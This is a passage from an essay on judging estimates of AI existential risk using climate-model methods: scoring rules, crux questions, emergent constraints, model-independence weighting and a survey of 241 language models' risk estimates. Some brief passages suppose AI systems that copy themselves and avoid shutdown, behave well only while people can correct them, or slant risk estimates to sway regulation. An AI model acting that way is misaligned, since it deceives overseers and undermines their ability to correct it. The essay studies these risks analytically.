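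They also have a mathematical argument, which would apply even if skill did carry over. Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a large set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F reports them exactly, but G never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a true probability of one in a million. F is the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring higher than G.

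The answer depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01. The forecasts differ only for the fraction ε of events whose true probability is below the floor. For those events, F's expected logarithmic score is better by an amount of order ε, so the average advantage over all events is of order ε². Luck makes the average score over N events vary by about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to stand out, this variation has to be much smaller than ε², which gives:

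N ~ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts (logarithmic score)

With the Brier score the average advantage is only of order ε³, so:

N ~ 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion forecasts (Brier score)

Much of the difficulty comes from how Narayanan and Kapoor set up the example. F and G forecast different events, so most of the difference between their scores comes from which events each happened to get. If they forecast the same events, their scores would be identical wherever the true probability was at least 1%, which would remove that noise. The number of forecasts needed would then be of order 1/ε², and works out to roughly 100,000 under either rule. This is still far more than anyone has made about AI, but it is a thousandth of the original figure for one rule and a ten-millionth for the other.

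The assumption that true probabilities are spread evenly matters even more, because it means that only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. A test designed to catch G would ask about nothing else. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 1,000 independent events that really have a probability of one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them happens. If 1% had been right, the probability of that would have been:

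0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

Even 300 such events would cast serious doubt on G, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no scoring rule adequately penalises this kind of error holds for a record of mostly everyday questions, but not for a record of rare events.

There is no such series for extinction. To reject the AI experts' 3% with the same confidence, we would need about 100 independent worlds to survive until 2100, and we have only one. Forecasters could be tested on other rare disasters, such as dam failures or reactor accidents, and someone who exaggerated the risk of all of those would probably exaggerate the risk of extinction too. But a good record on dam failures would not answer the objection about elections and aliens. A thousand questions about rare AI accidents in the next five years would be more relevant but far from independent, because the same few developments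 in AI would determine most of the answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They also point out that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates severely, and infinitely if a forecaster gives 0% to an event that then happens. They conclude that an uncertain forecaster does best to report the high end of their range, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the best report is strictly the mean. If a forecaster thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the mean is 0.37%, nearly four times the middle value. The mean is also the correct number for calculating expected losses, so reporting it is hardly an exaggeration.

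The severe penalty also applies only if the event happens and someone survives to score the forecast. A person who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million when it is really 1% will look right 99 times out of 100, so a track record is no better at exposing estimates that are far too low than ones that are far too high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave underestimates aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. That political view gives no reason to think low estimates are more accurate.

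The tournament's organisers tried to compensate for the lack of outcomes by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This method has worked in some settings where outcomes could also be checked, such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for extinction, because it requires that forecasters can get closer to the truth by trying harder. Now that the tournament's medians are public, participants in a future tournament could also score well by staying close to them.

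### Testing one part of a risk model

Researchers can check some parts of an explicit risk model without waiting for a catastrophe. Insurers test flood models against flood records. In their account of the workshop on risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent records exist for AI catastrophes, since the events have not occurred and near misses are poorly documented. They suggest using randomised trials to validate individual components. For example, some novices could attempt one step of a cyberattack with an AI system and others without. Researchers can then compare the measured difference with the one the risk model assumed, and then put the measured figure into the model.

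The trials would have to be fairly large. Suppose a risk model assumes that AI raises a novice's chance of completing a step from 10% to 20%. A trial with 100 people in each group would detect a real difference of that size only about half the time, while one with 300 in each group would detect it more than 90% of the time. Most published estimates for such steps come from experts or language models imitating experts, so even a modest programme of trials could replace guesses with measurements.

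There is already some evidence that guesses about this kind of step can be wrong. Respondents to the survey that Epoch AI analysed gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that AI could meaningfully help non-experts create such threats. But the rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, so it is a weaker check than a trial.

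When no outcome is available, Jackson and colleagues propose examining how a model behaves internally. If the final answer hardly changes when an input varies widely, an error in that input does little harm. Analysts can also calculate Shapley values, which divide the result among the inputs by how much each contributes, and check whether the inputs keep the same ranking when different experts supply the numbers. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong, as climate models that share a mistaken cloud formula would be.

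Trials can measure whether AI helps a novice, but not how many people will try to attack or how a government will react to the first disaster. An estimate that multiplies one validated probability by four guesses is still a guess, although validating one narrows down where the rest of the uncertainty lies.

### Questions on which rival views differ

Another approach is to choose questions on which people with rival views of catastrophe expect different answers. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for a project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential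 catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that the project's arguments were not what had changed their minds.

The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would mostly be known by 2030 and would shift their estimates as much as possible. For each one, participants estimated how likely a yes was and what their probability of catastrophe would be after a yes and after a no. The best question for both groups was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar AI testing organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The project's researchers expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

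A yes-or-no question can bring two sides closer together on average only if they disagree about how likely a yes is. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is an average of what they would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If both sides think a yes is equally likely, they should expect the gap between their estimates after the answer to be at least as large as it is today.

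As an invented example, suppose a concerned person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20% and thinks there is a 70% chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. That person would move to 26% if testers found them and 6% if they didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and the chance of finding the abilities at 20%, and would move to 0.4% or 0.05%. The gap between the two would grow from about 20 points to 26 if testers found the abilities, and shrink to 6 if they didn't. An observer who put the chance of finding them at 45%, halfway between the two estimates, would expect a gap of about 15 points. The real participants found no question nearly as good as this one.

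The figure of 5% also depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. If the typical sceptic multiplied their estimate by ten, from 0.12% to 1.2%, they would regard it as a dramatic change of mind, but the gap would shrink by only about one point, or 5%. The project also found that for at least half the participants in each group, some question was 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether AI would cause a catastrophe, which is a lot for a question that will be settled seventy years before the deadline for the catastrophe.

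The results suggest that forecasts of AI progress are a poor way to judge between the two groups. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If the sceptics became certain of this and changed nothing else, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. AI's near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes. The groups did disagree about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

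The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about research on controlling AI systems, whereas the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. An answer that satisfied one group would often not persuade the other, so a single set of scores is unlikely to produce weights that everyone accepts.

More of the 2022 tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence. The institute's researchers leave open whether being right about 2030 is a reason to trust a forecaster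 about 2100.

### Emergent constraints

Climate scientists have a more formal way to connect an observation today with a future nobody can observe yet. Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities*, contrast their problem with hurricane forecasting, where modellers see many storms a year and can rebuild their models after each failure. The future climate will happen only once. An emergent constraint therefore relies on differences between models. Researchers look for an observable quantity X that varies from model to model and tracks a future quantity Y across the ensemble:

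Y = f(X) + error

Scientists usually fit a straight line through the models, measure X on the real Earth and read off the corresponding Y. The result's uncertainty comes from how widely the models scatter around the line and how precisely scientists can measure X. Unlike performance weighting, the method does not penalise a model for matching observations poorly, because an unrealistic model can still help establish the line.

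The best-established example is the feedback in which melting snow leads to further melting, as melting sea ice does. Models differ almost threefold in how strong this feedback will be as the climate warms. The feedback also occurs every spring, when satellites can measure it directly, and models with a strong feedback in spring also have a strong one under climate change. This relationship appeared in three successive generations of CMIP models.

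Few other constraints have held up so well. In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020) applied 11 published constraints on climate sensitivity, all developed on older models, to the new models of CMIP's sixth phase. Almost all the relationships weakened, many of them greatly, and the resulting 66% ranges were on average 51% wider than with the fifth phase. They also cite a 2018 study by Caldwell and others that found a credible mechanism behind only four of 19 such constraints. One of the five constraints that Caldwell and others tested on newer models passed.

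One of the 11 constraints infers climate sensitivity from how much global temperature varies from year to year. The researchers derived the expected relationship from a simple physical model before testing it on the ensemble. Even so, the constraint worked for the fifth phase but not for the sixth. Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024) set out to explain this failure in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints*. A physical argument makes a constraint more credible, but testing the constraint requires new models.

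Williamson and colleagues describe several ways constraints fail. A researcher who searches through enough pairs of variables will find some that correlate by chance. A process missing from every model can also distort the line. For years most models had no nitrogen cycle, for example, although a nitrogen shortage may limit how much extra carbon plants can absorb as carbon dioxide rises. If the climate passes a tipping point, small fluctuations observed beforehand may be a poor guide to how it behaves afterward.

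Spurious emergent constraints on AI catastrophe are easy to produce. The tournament's superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that occurred and 0.38% to extinction, and the experts gave 24.6% and 3%. A straight line through those two points, extended to 100% because the outcomes did occur, implies an extinction risk of about 16%. This estimate is worthless because any two points lie on a line, and this one is extended far beyond both of them. With 38 resolved questions to choose from, a researcher using the usual 5% threshold would also expect about two to correlate by chance with beliefs about extinction.

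Adding more forecasters would add points without giving a better reason to trust the line. In a climate model, the same equations produce both the spring melt and the long-term melt, so the link between them comes from physics. Forecasters who expect rapid progress may also expect a high risk because of their temperament or whom they talk to. The 2023 project found that one highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

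A constraint on AI risk would need explicit models in which the same mechanism produces both the early observation and the later harm. For ransomware, several teams could model how AI affects each step of an attack, then check whether the models that predict more success for novices in a trial also predict larger annual losses. A second set of models, built without knowledge of the first result, could then test the relationship, as CMIP's sixth phase tested the older constraints. Loss of control is harder because it may involve something like a tipping point. If AI systems behave well while people can still correct them and stop doing so once people can't, observations of today's systems would look reassuring whether or not a catastrophe lay ahead.

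## Models that share code, data or ideas

The major climate models agree that the current rise in carbon dioxide will warm the world by around 0.2°C a decade, and that the warming will be stronger at high latitudes, over land, at night and in winter. How to interpret that agreement had been an important question for at least 15 years when *Independence day* appeared in 2017 on a blog that James Annan shares with the climate scientist Julia Hargreaves. A good fit to observations doesn't answer that question, because two models that fit well may share code.

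### How much agreement is worth

Suppose each model has a 70% chance of being right about whether a region will become wetter or drier, and we start out thinking both are equally likely. If one model predicts wetter, the probability that the region will become wetter rises to 70%. If three models with independent errors all predict wetter, the odds are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If the second and third models are copies of the first under other names, the probability is still 70%.

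The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2018), in *Model Independence Day*, describes two ways in which agreement between models can mislead. The models may be the same model, which makes one of them redundant, or they may have entirely separate histories and still share a false assumption about the world. A search for copied code can find only the first problem.

A short calculation shows how much related errors matter when we average. Suppose the errors of N models each have a variance of s², and every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their sum is Ns² from the models individually, plus N(N − 1)ρs² from the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

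variance of the average error = (s²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For independent models it would be s²/N. So N related models reduce the error only as much as a smaller number of independent ones would:

effective number of models = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 30 models and an assumed correlation of 0.3, this is 30/9.7, or about 3.

| Error correlation | 5 models | 10 models | 30 models | Unlimited models |
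|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many models are added. This fits Schmidt's report that the average of a real ensemble stops improving after 10 or 15 models. But using a single ρ is a simplification, because two versions of a model from one centre may have nearly identical errors, while two models from different centres may have little in common. Climate scientists therefore need to know which models are related.

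### Tracing a model's relatives

One way to find out which models are related is to compare only their output. Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, measured how much models' control simulations differed in their variations of temperature or rainfall over space and time. They then used hierarchical clustering, which typically joins the two most similar models into a group, then the next most similar models or groups, until all are joined in one tree. Models from the same institution were close together in the tree, as were models that shared versions of an atmospheric component and successive versions of the same model.

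*Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, a follow-up on CMIP's fifth phase, found that most of the new models were strongly tied to their predecessors and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. So when a new generation of models produces the same results as the last, the agreement is partly due to reused code.

The other way is to trace the code itself. In 2023, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson did this for 167 models from 38 centres and grouped them by common ancestry into 14 families, according to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024). They concentrated on the code for atmospheric physics because scientists think it contributes most to the uncertainty about climate sensitivity, according to the earth science magazine Eos. The three largest families made up 52% of the models in CMIP's fifth phase and about 70% in its sixth.

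Models from different countries often share components. According to the component list that Sanderson and colleagues compiled for the fifth phase, Australia's ACCESS1.0 has an atmosphere and land surface from the British Hadley Centre's family of models. Its ocean component also appears in two models from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States, and versions of its sea-ice component appear in American, Chinese and Norwegian models. Norway's NorESM1-M has the same atmosphere and land components as the American CCSM4, but a different ocean. Models also share smaller parts. Katzenberger and colleagues give the example of McICA, a scheme for calculating how radiation passes through a cloudy atmosphere, which is now in American, British, Canadian and Norwegian models.

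Modellers have good reasons to share. A reader of Schmidt's post brought up NEMO, an ocean model developed by a consortium and now used by several centres, and asked what the team behind the tenth-best climate model should do if NEMO would improve its results. Switching is the obvious choice for the team, but it leaves the ensemble with one fewer ocean model and means that any error in NEMO affects one more of the ensemble's climate models.

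Models with a common ancestor don't always behave alike. In CMIP's sixth phase, the six models descended from the Hadley Centre's atmosphere model had very similar cloud feedbacks and above-average climate sensitivity. But in the two largest families, which had 17 and 14 models, climate sensitivity varied widely around the ensemble average. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium attributes such differences within families to tuning, since each modelling group sets the parameters of a shared component to suit the rest of its model.

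Kuma and colleagues also tested whether the models' ancestry affects the ensemble's result. They gave the oldest ancestors equal weight and divided each ancestor's weight among its descendants at every branch. This lowered the average climate sensitivity of the sixth phase by about 0.25°C and hardly changed that of the fifth. They concluded that part of the difference between the two phases came from large model families having too much weight in the sixth.

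### Weighting for independence

Independence weighting gives less weight to models that largely repeat others. The ClimWIP formula does this with a second term, which multiplies the weight a model gets for its performance:

independence weight of model i = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²))

Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j, and the sum runs over every other model j. The constant σ_S sets how close two models have to be to count as similar. It is separate from the σ that sets the strength of performance weighting. An exact copy has a distance of zero and adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum, while a very distant model adds almost nothing. The denominator is therefore roughly the number of copies of the model in the ensemble, so each of two copies gets half the weight it would get alone, and each of three gets a third.

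Sanderson and colleagues use the same form because they want the result to change as little as possible if somebody submits a duplicate of a model already in the archive. To measure the distance between two models, they calculate the root-mean-square difference between the models' maps for each of 12 quantities, divide it by the average difference between all pairs of models for that quantity, and add up the results.

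Suppose three identical models put the chance of some event at 2%, and a fourth, very different model puts it at 20%. With equal weights, the average is (2 + 2 + 2 + 20)/4 = 6.5%. With independence weights, each of the three copies has a weight of 1/3 and the fourth model has a weight of 1, so the average is (2 + 20)/2 = 11%.

It is harder to weight models that are similar but not identical. If the three models that give 2% are a distance of 0.5 from each other and 2 from the fourth, the answer depends on σ_S:

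| σ_S | Share of the weight for the distant model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 45% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 34% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 26% | 6.8% |

When σ_S is very small, no two models count as similar, and when it is very large, all four count as copies. Either extreme gives the models roughly equal weights. Sanderson and colleagues choose a value that makes models in the archive with a known common origin count as similar, so the formula still depends on prior knowledge of how the models are related.

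### Copying or converging on the truth

The main objection to giving less weight to models with similar outputs is that models can resemble each other because they are all becoming more accurate. Two perfect models would have identical outputs, so this method would halve the weight of each.

Geometry shows when this is a problem. Let D₁ and D₂ be the root-mean-square distances of two models from the observations of some quantity, and S the distance between the models. Squaring the difference between their errors and averaging over the map gives:

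S² = D₁² + D₂² − 2ρD₁D₂

Here ρ measures how closely two models' errors match from place to place. If two poor models are each 1.0 away from the observations and only 0.2 away from each other, ρ is 0.98, so their errors are almost the same and they should share a vote. If two good models are each 0.2 from the observations and about 0.28 from each other, ρ is zero, so their errors are unrelated and each should get a full vote. With a σ_S of 0.5, the formula gives them nearly equal weights, 0.54 for each poor model and 0.58 for each good one.

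One reply is to compare the models' errors instead of their outputs. In 2013, Bishop and Abramowitz developed a method that finds the combination of models with the smallest error against observations, and adding a copy of a model can't improve that combination. Sanderson and colleagues report that it reduced the error by 30% compared with a plain average. But to avoid negative weights, the method first has to transform the models' output, which may then no longer conserve mass or energy. It also uses only errors that are visible today. If every model leaves out the same process, one that matters only in a warmer world, their errors may look unrelated now and be nearly identical in 2100.

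Another reply, from Boé in 2018, is to judge similarity by the code, so that two models that reach the same answer with different code keep their full weight. Katzenberger and colleagues note that this is difficult in practice because models are complicated, use different programming languages and sometimes have licences that keep their code private. Shared code may also be correct, and two groups can write separate programs from the same mistaken paper. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that research groups share literature, evaluation data and ideas for representing processes, as well as parameterisations.

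Much of the disagreement is over what "independence" means. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, complain that climate scientists often mention it but rarely define it, and propose starting from the statistical definition. In statistics, two things are independent if learning about one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. No two decent climate models strictly meet this definition, because both resemble the Earth, so seeing one model's warming changes what we expect of the other's. Averaging depends instead on whether the models' errors are independent given the true climate, which we don't yet know for 2100.

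There is still no agreed measure of dependence between models. In a 2018 talk to philosophers of science, *Qualitative Differences in Attempts to Account for Climate Model Dependence*, Abramowitz called explicit attempts to deal with dependence extremely rare. A single duplicate may do little harm. Schmidt mentions that CMIP's fifth phase contained models that were basically the same under different names, and thinks this biased the average only slightly. One extra copy in an ensemble of 40 makes up 2.5% of the models, whereas the three largest families in the sixth phase made up 70%.

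### What 241 language models agree on

Estimates of AI catastrophe have few duplicates as obvious as those, with one recent exception. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the broad question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, word for word. Each language model gave a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk repeated every query five times on 6 November, at a total cost of about $35.

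| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0–70% | 3.5–15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

Someone who treated the language models as 241 independent experts could divide the standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points by the square root of 241 and report a risk of 10.2%, with a 95% interval from 9.6% to 10.8%. But if the correlation between their errors were only 0.3, the models would be equivalent to about 3.3 independent estimates, and with a correlation of 0.9 they would be equivalent to 1.1. Nobody can measure that correlation, since the true risk is unknown, but the models' errors are probably correlated because they learn from much of the same text.

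Kauk also thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. A word search found terms such as "surveys", "experts", "researchers" or "forecasters" in 18% of the explanations. The count is rough because an explanation that mentions researchers may not rely on a poll, and a language model may have learned from a poll it doesn't mention. The language models' median of 10% was also, perhaps by coincidence, the human median when the survey asked specifically about losing control of AI, which the language models named as the cause in 88% of their answers.

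Estimates from newer language models vary less. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released since, although the newer models' estimates were no higher on average. As with two climate models that produce similar output, there are two possible explanations. The newer models may have better information about what they can do and be converging on a better-grounded answer, or they may simply share more training data and similar alignment methods. Kauk found that more expensive language models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one at $16. This fits the first explanation, but more capable models may also just have learned more thoroughly what people have written about the risk.

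To try to separate the two, Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a language model's training and checking whether it still gives a similar answer. The arguments behind those estimates would remain in the training text, so a similar answer would rule out copied figures but not copied reasoning.

Repeated answers from one language model resemble an initial-condition ensemble of a single climate model. A little under half of the variation among Kauk's single answers was noise between runs, and averaging five runs removed most of that noise. Averaging measures that language model's answer more precisely, but it doesn't add an independent one.

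### Why human estimates are related

People disagree about AI risk far more than language models do, so they are clearly not all repeating one source. But their estimates can still fall into families, most visibly when they share an argument. Suppose three risk models all use Carlsmith's 40% for the premise that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy. If the right figure is 10%, all three results are four times too high, and averaging them does not reduce that error.

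Estimates can also be related because the people who make them belong to the same communities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI safety community as somewhat insular and say that its members have come to use a high p(doom) to show commitment to the cause. They add that forecasters overlap strongly with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has long taken existential risk seriously. They therefore see little reason to expect that combining many forecasts would improve accuracy.

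Selection can produce agreement even if people don't influence each other. Suppose half of all computer scientists put the risk at 2% and half at 20%, and those at 20% are four times as likely to go into AI safety. The average estimate is 11% among computer scientists but 16.4% in AI safety. Four out of five people in AI safety would say 20%, and they would have thought so before they met.

The consensus may still be right. People might enter the field because they have studied the arguments and found them convincing. Selection can also lower the average estimate among AI developers, because people who think AI is very dangerous may refuse to build it. Superforecasters earned their title on questions about politics and economics, where expecting little change is often a good strategy, so they may be slow to expect upheaval. The direction of the bias is hard to know, but agreement within each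 group is weaker evidence than the group's size suggests.

Published estimates also influence new ones. Someone who has read that AI researchers give 5% will find it hard to ignore that figure when asked for their own estimate. Climate modellers may be similarly influenced by other groups' climate sensitivities. The 2022 tournament gives some evidence that this influence is limited. Its participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, and few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a follow-up study that traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If so, the tournament's effective number of estimates may be closer to the number of worldviews than to the number of people.

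### The circularity of simulated experts

Explicit risk models can also inherit opinions from language models. In the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, some participants worried about using language models to simulate human experts, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether it works. Human experts who understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare, and their time is expensive. Studies have found that simulated experts' estimates can correlate closely with those of real experts, and that their answers about cybersecurity are coherent and plausible in direction, though not yet shown to be accurate.

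A language model whose estimates correlate closely with those of human experts is useful as a cheap substitute for them but less useful as a second opinion, since the agreement may come from training on what the experts wrote. Jackson and colleagues write that such estimates reflect the training data and later refinement. They cite Selby and others, who found that language models favour well-documented contexts and are inconsistent with one another.

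The same problem affects comparisons within a study. The study that applied Murray and colleagues' method to nine kinds of cyberattack took its numbers for eight of them from a language model simulating several experts, so most of its results depend on one model's estimates of how AI helps attackers. Giving the simulated experts different backgrounds varies the answers, as changing the parameters of one climate model does, but all the answers still come from the same language model.

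When the subject is AI itself, Jackson and colleagues see a further problem, which they call "epistemic circularity". The system estimating the risk has the same design as the systems it is assessing. If an AI system can tell that its answers will influence how strictly people regulate AI, it might slant them. Its estimates could then be least reliable when the danger is greatest. Jackson and colleagues recommend validating simulated experts and combining them with human oversight, rather than excluding them altogether.

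### What a family tree of risk estimates would record

Jackson and colleagues argue that when risk models built on different assumptions give similar results, we should have more confidence in them. To apply this, we need to know whether the assumptions really differ. Climate scientists can look up much of this, because CMIP has required modelling centres to report details of their models since its sixth phase. A p(doom) usually comes with no such record. The table below lists what such a record could contain.

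| Connection | In a climate model | In an estimate of AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Components taken from another model | Premises or scenarios taken from an earlier argument |
| Inputs | Parameters and the data used to tune them | Forecasts, surveys and benchmark scores behind each number |
| Earlier results | Other groups' published climate sensitivity | Estimates the person had seen before answering |
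| People | Modelling centre | Employer, funder, community and the experts consulted |
| Versions | Successive versions of one model | Revisions, and which language model played any simulated experts |

Part of this record may be created for other reasons. The workshop's participants wanted a system that tracks the assumptions behind each number in a risk model and the evidence for them, so that analysts notice when an assumption goes out of date. The same entries would show when two risk models depend on the same survey. The record would be much less complete for personal judgements, since people can list the reports they have read but not every conversation that influenced them.

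Filling the gaps by measuring how close the estimates are, as the climate formula does, would be a mistake. A climate model's output is a set of maps with thousands of points, and two unrelated models will hardly ever match on all of them. An estimate of AI risk is one number, so unrelated estimates can easily match. If three people arrive at 2% by separate routes, their agreement is a reason to take 2% more seriously, but the formula would treat them as copies and raise the average from 6.5% to 11%.

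Independence also doesn't show that an estimate is good. If someone who knows nothing about AI picked 70% at random, that estimate would be unrelated to the others in the tree and would get full weight. Sanderson and colleagues limit this problem by multiplying independence by skill, but the record of AI forecasts is too short and indirect to do the same for estimates of catastrophe.

Even with a complete family tree of models, researchers must decide where one family ends and another begins. Kuma and colleagues counted their two largest families separately, despite their common ancestor, because the branches split in the 1980s. For AI risk, such a decision could change the combined estimate by a factor of two. Suppose five people who have read the same report on power-seeking AI give 5%, 5%, 6%, 8% and 10%. A sixth, with a different argument for the same danger, gives 20%. Two forecasters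 who reason from the history of past technologies give 0.3% and 0.5%. If each family's average gets equal weight, the combined estimate is 9.1% when the sixth person counts as a separate family and 4.7% when grouped with the first five.

| Grouping | Average |
|---|---|
| Eight separate estimates | 6.9% |
| Three families (the report's readers, the sixth person, the two forecasters) | 9.1% |
| Two families (everyone who argues from power-seeking, the two forecasters) | 4.7% |

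The sixth person is in the same family as the report's readers if we group people by the belief that capable AI systems will tend to seek power, but in a separate family if we group them by the list of premises they used. Both groupings are reasonable, so whoever compiles the estimates should publish the average under each.

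## What the spread between models does and does not measure

After choosing weights, a researcher still has to interpret the ensemble spread, which is how far apart the models' results lie. In CMIP's third phase, 19 models had climate sensitivities between 2.1°C and 4.4°C. The same results can give a 90% range of 2.1–4.4°C or only 2.7–3.4°C, depending on how the researcher thinks the models relate to the real climate.

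### Two ways the truth could relate to the models

Suppose 19 people measure a table with slightly inaccurate tape measures. Their results scatter around the table's true length, and the average tends to get closer to it as more people measure. Now suppose someone guesses a stranger's height from the heights of 19 of the stranger's neighbours. Measuring more neighbours gives a better estimate of the town's average height, but the stranger will still be taller or shorter than average.

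Climate scientists have interpreted ensembles in both ways. On the truth-centred reading, models scatter around the truth like the measurements of the table. On the statistically indistinguishable reading, the truth is one more draw from the same population as the models, like the stranger. Annan and Hargreaves (2011), in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles*, express the two as:

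truth-centred: model i = T + eᵢ

indistinguishable: model i = M + eᵢ and T = M + e_T

T is the truth, M is the centre of the population of models, and each e is a random error with standard deviation σ. Averaging N models reduces only the part of the error that differs between them, so the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average is:

truth-centred: σ / √N

indistinguishable: σ × √(1 + 1/N)

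The standard deviation of climate sensitivity in CMIP's third phase was 0.69°C, according to Knutti and colleagues. With that value, the two formulas give:

| Models averaged | Typical error if truth-centred | Typical error if indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69°C | 0.98°C |
| 5 | 0.31°C | 0.76°C |
| 20 | 0.15°C | 0.71°C |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.69°C |

The truth-centred reading gives the narrow range of 2.7–3.4°C. Under this reading, each of the 19 models is equally likely to be above or below the truth, so the number of models below it behaves like the number of heads in 19 coin tosses. The chance of five or fewer heads is about 3%, as is the chance of five or fewer tails, so the truth has a better than 90% chance of lying between the sixth-lowest and sixth-highest models. The indistinguishable reading gives 2.1–4.4°C, because under it a range that contains 90% of the models has a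 90% chance of containing the truth.

In a 2010 post on the blog julesandjames, *Reliability of IPCC AR4 CMIP3 ensemble*, James Annan compared the two ranges and called the narrow one absurd. If the truth-centred reading were right, scientists could predict the climate almost perfectly by building enough models, without learning anything new about how it works.

The truth-centred reading also conflicts with Knutti and colleagues' finding that averaging leaves more than half of a single model's error in present-day temperature. With 22 models, the remaining error was two to three times what it would have been if the models' errors were independent. Under the indistinguishable reading, every model's error includes e_T, so the error of the average should level off at 1/√2, or 71%, of a single model's error as models are added. Sharing e_T also means that any two models' errors have a correlation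 of 0.5, so the effective number of models could never exceed two.

Some researchers tried to defend the truth-centred reading by assuming that the ensemble contains fewer independent models than it appears to. Annan and Hargreaves show that this still gives too much confidence. If the third phase contained just eight independent models, the chance that all eight were on the same side of the truth would be 1 in 128, so the full range of 2.1–4.4°C would contain the true climate sensitivity with a probability of more than 99%. That is hard to believe when all the models share some limitations.

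Christiansen (2020), in *The Blessings of high Dimensionality*, treats both readings as special cases of one formula:

mean squared error of the average ≈ B² + σ_obs² + σ_mod² / K

K is the number of models and σ_mod is their spread. The observations scatter by σ_obs around their own centre, and B is the distance between that centre and the models' centre. When B is zero, the formula gives the truth-centred result if σ_obs is also zero, and the indistinguishable result if σ_obs equals σ_mod.

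Christiansen then compared 45 models from CMIP's fifth phase with temperatures observed between 1980 and 2005. For yearly global averages, the observations were usually near the middle of the models. For monthly departures from normal at individual places, the observations looked like output from one more model. Christiansen attributes the difference to modellers tuning their models to match large-scale averages. Nobody can tune a model to the global temperature of 2100, so the good fit for recent decades is no reason to apply the truth-centred reading to projections.

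### Testing the spread with a rank histogram

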